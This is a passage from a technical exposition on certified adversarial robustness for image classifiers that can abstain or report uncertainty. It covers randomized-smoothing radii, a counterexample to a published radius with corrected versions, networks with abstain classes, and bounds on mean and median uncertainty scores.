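An earlier method, from Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues' *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, also lets the base classifier reject noisy copies, but its smoothed classifier always returns a class. The method puts a denoiser, a second network that removes the noise from each copy, in front of a pretrained network. The pretrained network is often unsure about the denoised copies, so the method adds a "rejector" that can discard some of them, which improves accuracy considerably. As Däubener and colleagues explain, the method limits the runner-up's share of the votes to what remains after subtracting A's share and the rejections.

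In the example, that leaves 0.10, and the radius is 0.25 × (0.524 + 1.282) = 0.45. No other class can overtake A within this distance, but rejections could make up 52% of the votes at its edge, so the larger radius does not protect against an attack that raises uncertainty.

### When R_CC is larger than the plain radius

Adding a way to fail might be expected to shrink the certified radius. For many inputs it changes nothing, because almost no noisy copies are uncertain, and for some it even enlarges the radius. Suppose that the uncertain copies come mostly from B, so that the votes are 0.79 for A, 0.10 for "uncertain", 0.08 for B and 0.03 for the rest. Then

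R_CC = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.79) − Φ⁻¹(0.10)) = 0.25 × (0.806 + 1.282) = 0.52,

which is larger than the plain radius of 0.47. The opposition to A has grown from 0.20 to 0.21 of the votes, but it is now more divided. The smoothed classifier returns whichever answer has the most votes, even if that is less than half, so A only has to beat the largest rival.

Subtracting one radius from the other gives the condition that Däubener and colleagues state. R_CC exceeds R exactly when

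Φ⁻¹(p_B) − Φ⁻¹(v) > Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ).

The left side is how far the strongest rival drops on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and the right side is how far A drops. In the example with R_CC = 0.52, the rival drops by 0.245 and A by only 0.035. In the example with R_CC = 0.34, A drops by 0.317 while the strongest rival rises by 0.195.

Since A can only lose votes to "uncertain", the right side is never negative. R_CC can therefore be larger only if the strongest rival has less than p_B, which means that B must lose votes and "uncertain" must receive fewer than B originally had. The condition is harder to meet when A's share of the votes is close to 1, because Φ⁻¹ is steep there. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers Φ⁻¹ about ten times as much as a drop from 0.60 to 0.59.

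The possible gain is also limited. Every copy that voted for B now votes for either "confident B" or "uncertain", so at least one of these answers gets at least half of B's original vote. In the example, half of that vote is 0.075, so R_CC cannot exceed 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.440) = 0.57, whatever score or threshold the operator chooses.

None of this can happen if the certificate uses the simpler bound on the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues' own procedure estimates only the winner's vote from samples and assumes that a single rival holds all the rest. With v = 1 − p_A,θ, the formula becomes

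R_CC = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ),

and the plain radius becomes σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since p_A,θ is at most p_A, the radius with uncertainty cannot be the larger one. For the votes that gave 0.52, it is 0.40 against a plain radius of 0.42. The simple version also needs the winner to hold more than half the votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the true runner-up's vote can give a positive radius even when the winner has less than half, and that it helps most when the noise is strong and the votes are spread out.

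### The price of an asymmetric threshold

Däubener and colleagues conclude that the ideal score is asymmetric around a decision boundary, low on the side where the input lies and high on the other. A simple model shows the drawback of this asymmetry.

For a two-class classifier with a flat boundary and σ = 0.5, an input on A's side, 0.42 from the boundary, gets votes of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. A second input lies at the same distance on B's side. The classifier is uncertain in a band along the boundary.

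| Band of uncertain inputs | Votes at the first input (A, uncertain, B) | R_CC, input on A's side | R_CC, input on B's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 wide on each side | 0.74, 0.11, 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 wide, all on B's side | 0.80, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 wide on each side | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

With the narrow symmetric band, the drops in A's and B's votes cancel exactly, so the certificate covers confidence without reducing the radius. The band on B's side adds 0.10 to the first input's radius and subtracts 0.10 from the second's. It affects the smoothed classifier in the same way as moving the boundary 0.10 towards B. Inputs between the old and new boundaries, which the plain smoothed classifier labels B, are now confidently labeled A.

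A large R_CC therefore doesn't extend the plain guarantee. R and R_CC belong to two different smoothed classifiers, and at distances between 0.42 and 0.52 from the first input, they return different labels. For a flat boundary, the asymmetry helps one class and hurts the other. Real boundaries are curved and separate many classes, and correct inputs are not spread evenly on both sides, so the gain and the loss may not be equal. Still, a larger R_CC for some inputs is worthwhile only if the other classes don't lose accuracy or radius as a result.

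In the last row, the band is wide enough to make "uncertain" the runner-up to A. The certified radius is 0.23, but in this model "uncertain" overtakes A only at a distance of 0.33. The certified radius is smaller because the proof has to allow for uncertain inputs that fill a whole half-space, whereas here they form a strip with B behind it.

### What "uncertainty stays low" means

Suppose A has 0.35 of the votes, "uncertain" has 0.33, B has 0.20 and the rest have 0.12. Then R_CC = 0.25 × (−0.385 + 0.440) = 0.014. This radius is tiny but positive, even though 65% of the noisy copies are not confidently A. A similarly weak winner can have a larger radius. In a ten-class problem, let A have 0.40, "uncertain" 0.10, and the other nine classes 0.50 between them, with none above 0.10. R_CC is then 0.26, and near the edge of that ball A is guaranteed only 22% of the votes.

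At every input within R_CC, more noisy copies are guaranteed to receive "confident A" than receive "uncertain" or any other single answer. Because "uncertain" gets fewer votes than "confident A", it always gets less than half of the total, so the median score over the noisy copies stays below θ throughout the ball.

The average score can be above θ even when A wins the vote. If 60% of the copies are confidently A with an entropy of 0.90 and 40% are uncertain with an entropy of 1.09, then A wins at θ = 0.95, but the average entropy is 0.98. Certifying the average requires a different calculation, because each vote records only whether a copy's score is below the threshold.

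R_CC also does not limit the score that the base classifier gives to x + δ without noise, so it protects a system only if the operator deploys the smoothed classifier. In the flat-boundary model with a band 0.10 wide on each side, a perturbation of 0.33 moves the first input into the band. A system that runs only the base classifier then withholds its prediction, while the smoothed classifier still returns "confident A" for perturbations up to 0.42.

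Smoothing can even remove a narrow uncertain band. At the centre of the band, where the base classifier is most unsure, 42% of the noisy copies are confidently A, 42% are confidently B and only 16% are uncertain. In this model, the smoothed classifier never returns "uncertain", including at the centre, where A and B are tied. It could do so only if the band were wider than 0.86σ, which is 0.43 here. A confident smoothed answer near such a boundary therefore does not show that the input is clear-cut.

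An operator who wants a stronger guarantee can get one from the same votes. The worst-case limits hold for the vote of any answer, and Zargarbashi and colleagues give them in closed form for Gaussian noise, whatever the model or the input. For the example with 0.70 for A and 0.20 for "uncertain", they give these radii:

| What must hold at every input in the ball | Radius |
|---|---|
| A has more votes than any other answer (R_CC) | 0.34 |
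| A leads every other answer by at least 10 percentage points | 0.28 |
| A has more than half of all votes | 0.26 |
| "Uncertain" has at most 30% of the votes | 0.16 |

The majority requirement gives the same radius as the simple formula σ Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ). The simple formula therefore gives a smaller radius but a stronger guarantee, that most noisy copies are confidently classified as A.

Cohen and colleagues described an attack on the plain radius that makes a system that estimates the votes from samples abstain, although the true winner has not changed. Just inside R_CC, the attacker only has to bring "uncertain" almost level with A. To counter this, Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a lead instead of a bare win. The lead of 10 points is easy to detect with 10,000 noisy copies, so at a distance of 0.28 the attack would almost always fail.

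### Moving the threshold

The threshold θ determines which noisy copies count as uncertain, and R_CC does not change steadily as θ moves. If θ is above the highest possible score, no copy is uncertain, so the extra class is empty and R_CC equals R. If θ is at or below the lowest possible score, every copy is uncertain, and the smoothed classifier returns "uncertain" for every input.

The running example might pass between these extremes as follows.

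| Threshold | A | B | Others | Uncertain | Smoothed answer | Certified radius of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the maximum score | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | A | 0.47 |
| High | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 | A | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.24 | A | 0.31 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.48 | A | 0.01 |
| Very low | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.69 | Uncertain | 0.26 |
| At or below the minimum score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Uncertain | Unlimited |

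In this example, lowering the threshold slightly removes votes from B, whose copies lie near the boundary, and R_CC grows. Lowering it further removes votes from A, and R_CC shrinks, reaching zero when "uncertain" has as many votes as A. Below that threshold, the smoothed classifier withholds the prediction and R_CC no longer applies.

The system in the last row is perfectly robust but never answers, so an operator has to judge the radius together with the share of correct answers that the system still gives. To choose θ, Däubener and colleagues classify noisy copies of validation images drawn from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and look for the strictest threshold that lowers the smoothed classifier's accuracy by only about 1%. A threshold chosen on clean images would work poorly, since noise tends to flatten a network's output and can push even easy inputs over the threshold.

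The threshold also affects which change an attacker can cause most easily. At the high setting, "uncertain" has 0.10 of the votes and B has 0.08, so either could overtake A first. At the medium setting, "uncertain" is much closer than B to overtaking A. R_CC is stricter than necessary for an operator who considers a withheld prediction harmless and worries only about a confident wrong label. A separate radius, R_NCL, is meant for that case.

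### Certified abstention

Däubener and colleagues define R_CC only for inputs where a class wins the vote. The theorem treats all answers alike, however, so it should also apply when "uncertain" wins. Their paper does not take this step, but it follows directly. Let p_U be the vote for "uncertain" and p_1 the largest vote for any confident class. Then the smoothed classifier returns "uncertain" at every input within

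(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_1)).

With σ = 0.5, p_U = 0.85 and p_1 = 0.10, the radius is 0.25 × (1.036 + 1.282) = 0.58.

This is useful because a deployed system has only the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose the system receives x and withholds its prediction, and the original input x₀ was less than 0.58 away. Then x₀ lies in the ball around x, so the smoothed classifier also returns "uncertain" for x₀, and the system would have withheld its prediction on the original input too. An attack smaller than 0.58 therefore cannot have caused the abstention.

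An operator who expects attacks of up to 0.5 could use the radius to sort withheld cases. Those with a radius of at least 0.5 are ordinary hard cases. An abstention with 0.45 of the votes for "uncertain" and 0.40 for A has a radius of only 0.03, so an attack may have caused it, but it may equally be a naturally borderline case. A person could review cases with a small radius first, or the system could collect a new image from another camera.

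The same radius protects against overconfidence attacks. If the smoothed classifier returns "uncertain" with a radius of 0.58, no perturbation smaller than 0.58 can make the answer confident.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies that an input a content filter flags as unsafe stays flagged under attack. The share of noisy copies that are flagged must stay above a chosen level τ. Raising τ strengthens the guarantee but shrinks the radius. If "uncertain" received 0.85 of the votes under Gaussian noise, the radius would be 0.52 for τ = 0.5 and 0.26 for τ = 0.7.

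Certified abstention differs from a failed certification, although some papers call both "abstaining". Suppose that A has 0.48 of the votes, B has 0.47 and "uncertain" has 0.05. The model is confident on nearly all copies, but a sampling test may not have enough samples to tell whether A or B is ahead, in which case it returns neither a class nor a radius. If "uncertain" instead has 0.85 of the votes, the test certifies "uncertain", and more samples would only confirm the result.

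*Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses certified radii to limit what a model's outputs reveal about its inputs, includes failed certifications when it reports radii. Omitting them would overstate the guarantee. In its attack experiments, the model must always return a label, since an attack could otherwise fail merely because the model abstained. Similarly, if an uncertainty-equipped classifier abstains both when "uncertain" wins and when the test fails, evaluations should count the two separately, because only the first can have a certified radius.

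## The radius within which no confident wrong label can appear

In some systems a confident mistake does much more harm than a withheld prediction. If a car's vision system is unsure about a stop sign, the car can slow down or hand control to the driver, but if the system confidently reads the sign as a speed limit, the car drives on. R_CC treats both outcomes as failures, so Däubener and colleagues define a second radius meant to exclude only the confident mistake. However, their proof has a gap, and the smoothed classifier can confidently return a wrong class inside the stated radius. A smaller radius or a stricter rule for returning a class repairs the guarantee.

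### Definition

Let p_A,θ again be the vote for "confident A", the winning answer at x. Let p_U be the vote for "uncertain" and p_B,θ the largest vote for any other confident class. The no-confident-label-change radius is

R_NCL = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ + p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_B,θ)).

The formula counts the uncertain votes on A's side, whereas R_CC treats them as a rival. The claim is that at every x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R_NCL, the smoothed classifier g_θ returns either "confident A" or "uncertain". With σ = 0.5 and votes of 0.70 for A, 0.20 for "uncertain", 0.08 for B and 0.02 for the rest,

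R_NCL = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.08)) = 0.25 × (1.282 + 1.405) = 0.67.

The same votes give an R_CC of 0.34, and the plain radius is 0.47. R_NCL is never smaller than R_CC, and the two are equal when no noisy copy is uncertain.

The two radii protect against different attacks. An attacker who wants the system to withhold a correct answer has to move the input by at least R_CC. R_NCL protects against an attacker who wants the system to act on a wrong label, but not against one who wants it to abstain, because R_NCL permits abstention at any distance. Neither radius helps if A was already the wrong class at x.

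R_NCL alone is a poor measure of a system's usefulness. As the operator lowers the threshold, more copies become uncertain, p_B,θ falls towards zero and R_NCL grows without limit. A model that abstains on every input never makes a confident mistake at any distance, but it also never answers correctly, and it has no R_CC because no class ever wins the vote. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) excludes such models by counting a detector as robust on an input only if it also classifies the unperturbed input correctly. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, for two-class problems, an abstain option can improve robustness only by reducing performance on ordinary inputs, no matter which inputs the model abstains on.

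### The gap in the proof

Däubener and colleagues reuse the proof of Cohen and colleagues but replace p_A with p_A,θ + p_U, which in effect treats "confident A or uncertain" as a single answer. The theorem then correctly shows that this combined answer has more votes than B within R_NCL.

g_θ returns the single answer with the most votes, so it can return B even when A and "uncertain" have more votes combined. For example, it returns B with 42% of the votes if A and "uncertain" split the other 58% evenly.

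The following counterexample is an independent check and does not come from the paper, but a table of the Gaussian distribution is enough to verify it. Suppose the base classifier's answer depends only on the position along the attack direction, measured from x in units of σ. It returns another class below −2.05, A from there to 0.58, "uncertain" from 0.58 to 1.41, and B beyond that. These regions reproduce the votes of the running example. As the attacker moves the input towards B, the votes change as follows:

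| Size of the perturbation | Confident A | Uncertain | A and uncertain together | Confident B | Smoothed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 | Confident A |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Confident A |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Confident A |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Confident B |

At a perturbation size of 0.60, inside the claimed radius of 0.67, the smoothed classifier confidently returns B. Its answer switches from A to B at about 0.50, without passing through "uncertain".

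This is an ordinary base classifier, unsure in a strip between two classes, as an uncertainty score is supposed to make it. The flat-boundary model fails in the same way. With an input 0.42 from the boundary and a band of uncertain inputs 0.10 wide on each side, the votes are 0.74 for "confident A", 0.11 for "uncertain" and 0.15 for "confident B", and R_NCL is 0.52. Yet the smoothed classifier returns "confident B" as soon as a perturbation toward the boundary exceeds 0.42, which is inside that radius.

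In that model, R_NCL is the distance to the far edge of the band, where the base classifier starts to answer "confident B". At that point B has exactly half the votes of the noisy copies. But B can win with less than half, because A and "uncertain" split the rest, so the formula overstates the true distance for any band width.

Däubener and colleagues report in their abstract that R_NCL is up to 20.93% larger than the plain radius on CIFAR-10. That comparison uses the published formula, so it does not hold for a smoothed classifier that returns the answer with the most votes. The paper's public listing, as archived in March 2025, showed only the original version of 27 October 2024 and no correction.

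### Radii that do hold

One repair keeps the smoothed classifier and changes the radius. B cannot win while A has more votes than B, whatever happens to "uncertain". Comparing A with B alone gives

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B,θ)) = 0.25 × (0.524 + 1.405) = 0.48.

Within this distance, "uncertain" may overtake A, which the guarantee permits, but B cannot. These votes do not allow a larger radius, because B wins just beyond 0.48 if the base classifier's small "others" region lies between A and "uncertain" instead of on the far side of A.

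The combined vote is still useful when A and "uncertain" have similar shares. To win, B must beat both of them, so it needs more than half of their combined vote. B therefore cannot win at distance d if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B,θ) + d/σ) < ½ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ + p_U) − d/σ).

The left side is the largest vote share B can have, and the right side is half the smallest share A and "uncertain" can have together. With votes of 0.50 for A, 0.48 for "uncertain" and 0.02 for B, comparing A with B alone gives a radius of 0.51, while this condition holds up to 0.81. In the running example, this condition gives only 0.47. Both arguments are valid, so an operator can use the larger radius.

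The example in which the operator gradually lowered the threshold shows how the corrected radius compares with the published formula and with R_CC:

| Threshold | Votes for A, uncertain, B | Published R_NCL | Corrected radius | R_CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the maximum score | 0.80, 0, 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| High | 0.79, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.70, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
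| Low | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A lower threshold still makes confident mistakes harder to cause, but the gain is smaller than the published formula indicates. At the medium setting, the gain over the plain radius is 0.12, not 0.33.

The other kind of repair changes the rule by which the smoothed classifier returns a class. One option is to return a class only if it has more than half of all the votes, and to withhold the prediction otherwise. B cannot reach half the votes within

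σ Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B,θ) = 0.5 × 1.405 = 0.70.

The drawback is that A also needs a majority, which is guaranteed only up to a radius of 0.26. Since p_A,θ + p_U cannot exceed 1 − p_B,θ, the majority radius is at least as large as R_NCL. The published values are therefore valid for a system that uses this rule.

The published formula is valid unchanged under a slightly weaker rule, where the system returns a class only if its lead over every other class is larger than the vote for "uncertain". Within R_NCL, A and "uncertain" together have more votes than B, so B's lead over A is too small for the system to return B. In the counterexample, B leads A by 0.15 at a distance of 0.60, but "uncertain" has 0.31, so the system withholds its prediction.

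| Rule for returning a class | No confident wrong label within | Confident A guaranteed within |
|---|---|---|
| It has the most votes | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Its lead over every other class exceeds the uncertain vote | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| It has more than half of all votes | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The stricter rules suit the car that can slow down at an unclear sign. The first rule is better for an operator with few people to review withheld cases, because it withholds the fewest.

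### Rejection inside the base classifier only

The method of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which rejects noisy copies only in the base classifier, gave a radius of 0.45 in the running example. It amounts to the first repair with a looser limit on B's vote, 0.10 instead of 0.08.

At the same distance, if rejected copies make up the largest share of the votes, the smoothed classifier of Sheikholeslami and colleagues still returns A, whereas g_θ returns "uncertain". Dropping the "uncertain" answer simplifies the guarantee, which then depends only on A's lead over every other class. But the smoothed classifier then cannot abstain on inputs where almost every copy is uncertain. The gains in the CIFAR-10 tests were mostly in accuracy on clean images, especially at medium and high noise levels.

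### Networks with an abstain class

Certificates that let a model either answer correctly or abstain are older than R_NCL. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an abstain class to the network and trained it with the other classes. Their certificate uses no random noise, so it applies to the network directly and has no sampling error.

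The certificate relies on interval bound propagation, which starts with the lowest and highest value that each input number can take within the attacker's ℓ∞ budget and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The calculation takes little compute, but the ranges get looser with every layer because the method does not account for neurons depending on the same input.

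Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, state the condition that this certificate checks. For true class A, abstain class a and every wrong class k, each input in the ball must satisfy

max(z_A − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0,

where z denotes the logits. Either A or the abstain class must individually score at least as high as k. The condition uses a maximum where R_NCL uses a sum, so it excludes the case in which a wrong class wins because A and "uncertain" split the support.

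The certificate requires only that, for each perturbation, either A or the abstain class beats k. Take B as k, and suppose that A's lead over B is u, which varies between −1 and 1 with the perturbation, while the abstain class's lead over B is 0.1 − u. Each lead is negative for some perturbations, but their average is always 0.05. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so one of the two classes always beats B. The verifier searches for the weighted average of the two leads that gives the best such proof.

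Training uses three terms: the ordinary loss on clean images, the worst-case loss for the correct class, and a worst-case loss that the network can keep low by choosing either the correct class or the abstain class. On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter certified an error below 63.63% for a budget of 8/255, and below 67.92% for 16/255. An error here is a confident wrong answer under some perturbation, or a failure on the clean image. The networks were already inaccurate on clean images, with error rates of 55.6% and 66.37%.

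The abstain class also lowers accuracy on easier data. On MNIST, Baharlouei and colleagues report an error on clean images of 2.27% for a network trained with interval bounds alone and 4.74% for one with an abstain class. A standard attack with a budget of 0.4 succeeded on 6.68% of images against the first network and 4.15% against the second.

Baharlouei and colleagues then gave the network several abstain classes, since one may not cover every kind of perturbed image. Four worked best on CIFAR-10. With ten, the shallow network did worse than with one, because it assigned all the attacked images to a few of the abstain classes and left the rest unused. Adding a training penalty for unused classes fixed this problem. Compared with a single abstain class, the method raised certified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST.

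### How much a reject option can add

Any certified classifier can serve as a detector if the system withholds every prediction it cannot certify. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) notes that such a system detects all adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, though it may also flag harmless inputs.

Tramèr showed that letting a robust classifier reject inputs roughly doubles the distance an attacker must move an input to get a wrong label accepted. Suppose a classifier returns the correct label everywhere within ε/2 of x, and a detector accepts an input x̂ only if the label is constant within ε/2 of x̂. If x̂ is at most ε from x, the midpoint between them lies in both balls, so if the detector accepts x̂, its label must be correct.

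The same argument applies to a plain smoothed classifier with no uncertainty score. In the running example, the plain radius at x is 0.47. Suppose the system returns a label only if the plain radius at its input is at least 0.20. For any accepted input x + δ, the balls around x and x + δ overlap whenever ‖δ‖ is below 0.47 + 0.20 = 0.67, so the system cannot return a wrong label within that distance. The plain radius shrinks by at most the distance the input moves, so the system keeps returning A up to 0.47 − 0.20 = 0.27. The uncertainty score gave almost the same radii under the lead rule, 0.67 and 0.28.

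The uncertainty score does better when most of the copies it flags would otherwise have voted for B. With vote shares of 0.79 for A, 0.10 for "uncertain", 0.08 for B and 0.03 for the rest, the lead rule excludes a confident wrong label up to a radius of 0.66 and guarantees A up to 0.43. The plain classifier with a minimum radius of 0.19 also reaches 0.66, but it guarantees A only up to 0.28. An uncertainty score therefore adds to the guarantee only if most of the noisy copies it flags would otherwise have voted for the wrong class.

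Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can turn a detector robust at distance ε into a classifier robust at ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier returns its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts and returns that input's label. The search is impractical for a neural network, but it requires no more training data, and Tramèr uses the result to test whether published claims are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly withstood ℓ2 attacks of size 2.9 on 75% of images. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known, usually because the detectors' designers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector.

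The certified results cannot overstate robustness in this way, and they are consistent with the factor of two. The detector of Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter has a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The best certified classifier without an abstain class in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, which are half the detector's budgets.

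## Guarantees on the uncertainty score itself

R_CC is a guarantee about a vote, so it does not limit how far an attacker can move the average score. Some systems depend on that score, such as a diagnostic program that might show a doctor its confidence and hand over the case when the confidence drops below 70%. Its operator needs a proof that a small perturbation cannot push a confidence of 90% below 70%.

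Randomized smoothing can certify the uncertainty score if it takes the mean or median of the scores on noisy copies of the input, instead of counting votes. Other methods bound the original network's score without adding noise.

### Bounding the average confidence

Kumar and colleagues keep the noisy copies but average the classifier's probabilities over them instead of counting votes. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest average and uses that average as its confidence. If the classifier gives class A a probability of 51% on one copy, that copy counts as 0.51 for A instead of a full vote.

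Let e be the average probability of A at x. The half-space argument shows how far this average can fall, because it works for fractional votes too. Let h(z), between 0 and 1, be the probability that the network gives A at point z. As before, X is a noisy copy of x, Y is a noisy copy of x + δ, and S is the half-space on the side that the perturbation moves away from, sized so that P(X in S) = e. Then

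E[h(Y)] − P(Y in S) = ∫_{outside S} h · (density of Y) − ∫_{inside S} (1 − h) · (density of Y).

Outside S, the density of Y is more than t times that of X, and inside S it is at most t times that of X. Replacing the density of Y by t times the density of X therefore makes the first integral smaller and the second one larger, so

E[h(Y)] − P(Y in S) ≥ t (E[h(X)] − P(X in S)) = t (e − e) = 0.

The worst network with an average of e gives A a probability of 1 on S and 0 everywhere else. At distance d, the average is therefore at least

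Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − d/σ),

and it stays above a floor c within the radius

σ (Φ⁻¹(e) − Φ⁻¹(c)).

With an average confidence of 0.90, σ = 0.5 and a floor of 0.70, the radius is 0.5 × (1.282 − 0.524) = 0.38. If an operator withholds predictions when one minus the average confidence reaches θ = 0.30, no perturbation smaller than 0.38 can cause a withheld prediction at this input. Such a perturbation can't change the label either, because a class with an average confidence above one half always has the highest average.

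### Using the whole distribution of scores

Using only the average score discards useful information. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns a top probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy. Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space, so the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere and no perturbation can change the average. The bound above depends only on the average, so it must also hold for a network that gives A a probability of 1 on 55% of the copies and gives another class a probability of 1 on the rest. With σ = 0.5, the average of such a network could fall to one half at a distance of 0.06.

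Kumar and colleagues therefore also record how the scores are distributed. Suppose that a quarter of the copies give A a probability of 0.6 and the other three quarters give it 1.0. The average is again 0.90, and it splits into layers:

average = 0.6 × (share of copies with at least 0.6) + 0.4 × (share of copies with 1.0).

Each share is a vote, so the half-space bound applies to it. Every copy scores at least 0.6, and that share cannot fall below 1. The share of copies that score 1.0 starts at 0.75 and is still at least Φ(0.674 − d/σ) at distance d. The average is therefore at least

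0.6 + 0.4 × Φ(0.674 − d/σ),

which stays above 0.70 as long as the Φ term exceeds 0.25. That holds up to a distance of 0.5 × (0.674 + 0.674) = 0.67.

| Size of the perturbation | Average confidence, from the mean alone | Average confidence, from the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

With more levels s_1 < s_2 < … < s_n, the bound has one layer per level, with height s_j − s_(j−1). In the worst case, A's probability falls in steps along the direction of the perturbation. The radius no longer has a simple formula, but the bound only decreases with distance, so a binary search finds the radius quickly.

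The gain is smaller when the shares are estimated from samples. Kumar and colleagues draw 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. With their error formulas, the radius from the mean alone falls from 0.38 to 0.36, while the radius from the distribution falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Their inequality allows an error of about 0.6 percentage points in every share, including the one that was exactly 1. The bound must then assume that 0.6% of the copies could give A a probability of zero, and at a distance of 0.51 an attacker could raise that 0.6% to 7%. If the operator fixes the two levels in advance and uses an exact binomial bound for each share, the radius is 0.65.

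The same bounds apply to the margin. The average margin over the noisy copies is never larger than the gap between the average probabilities of the top class and any other class, so a positive average margin proves that the top class still wins. This helps when no class reaches one half. If every copy returns (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) for classes A, B and C, the average margin of 0.15 proves that A wins, although A's average confidence is too low to prove it.

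### Radius and confidence in trained networks

Kumar and colleagues plotted plain radius against confidence for networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found a weak correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence and a small radius, and many ImageNet images had low confidence and a large radius. Images with small radii also did not look markedly different from those with large radii.

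Two features of the ImageNet test make the mismatch look larger. The network divides its probability among 1,000 classes, which generally lowers its confidence. Many of the images also have the same radius of about 0.95, because the test cannot certify a larger one with 100,000 copies at this noise level, even when the network assigns every copy to the same class. Neither explains the confident CIFAR-10 images with small radii.

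In the same networks, the distribution bound certified clearly more images than the bound based on the mean alone, for example at a radius of 0.25. To check that the gain did not come from a poor estimate of the mean, Kumar and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison using the sample average, with no allowance for sampling error. This gave the mean-only bound better results than could be proven, but it still did worse in most cases.

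Kumar and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee about calibration, but Emde and colleagues use the distribution bound to help derive their limits on calibration error.

### Median smoothing

The mean works well for confidence, which lies between 0 and 1, but badly for scores with a wide range. For a score between a and b, the formulas apply after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the average entropy is 0.80 and must stay below 0.95, with σ = 0.5. With three classes, the entropy is at most 1.10, and the mean alone gives a radius of 0.25. With 1,000 classes, the entropy could reach 6.91, and the radius is only 0.05. The radius is smaller because, in the worst case, a few copies have very high entropy, and a small shift makes them common enough to raise the average past the limit. If a score has no upper limit, the mean gives no guarantee.

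*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces the mean with the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. Its guarantee holds even when the score is unbounded and follows from the half-space argument in three steps.

Let s be the value that a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies of x do not exceed. For each copy, "the score is at most s" is a yes-or-no vote, so after a perturbation of size r the share of copies that satisfy it is still at least

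Φ(Φ⁻¹(Φ(r/σ)) − r/σ) = Φ(0) = 0.5.

At least half of the copies of x + δ then score s or less, so their median is at most s. In other words, the median score at distance r cannot exceed the Φ(r/σ) percentile of the scores at x. For an image whose noisy copies have the entropies in the last column below, and with σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises like this:

| Size of the perturbation | Percentile to read off at x | Highest possible median entropy |
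|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 66th | 0.82 |
| 0.42 | 80th | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 88th | 1.02 |

For a fixed threshold, let q be the share of noisy copies that score below θ. The median stays below θ within

σ Φ⁻¹(q).

In the table, 80% of the copies have an entropy below 0.95, so the radius for θ = 0.95 is 0.5 × 0.842 = 0.42. The radius does not depend on the number of classes. The percentiles also give the radius for every other threshold, so an operator can change θ later without computing new scores.

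The drawback is that the median does not depend on how high the upper half of the scores is. The median entropy can be 0.70 even if 49% of the copies have the maximum entropy, so the operator has to decide whether the median describes the input well enough to act on. The bound also works in the other direction, keeping a high median above θ. This protects against overconfidence attacks, much as certified abstention does.

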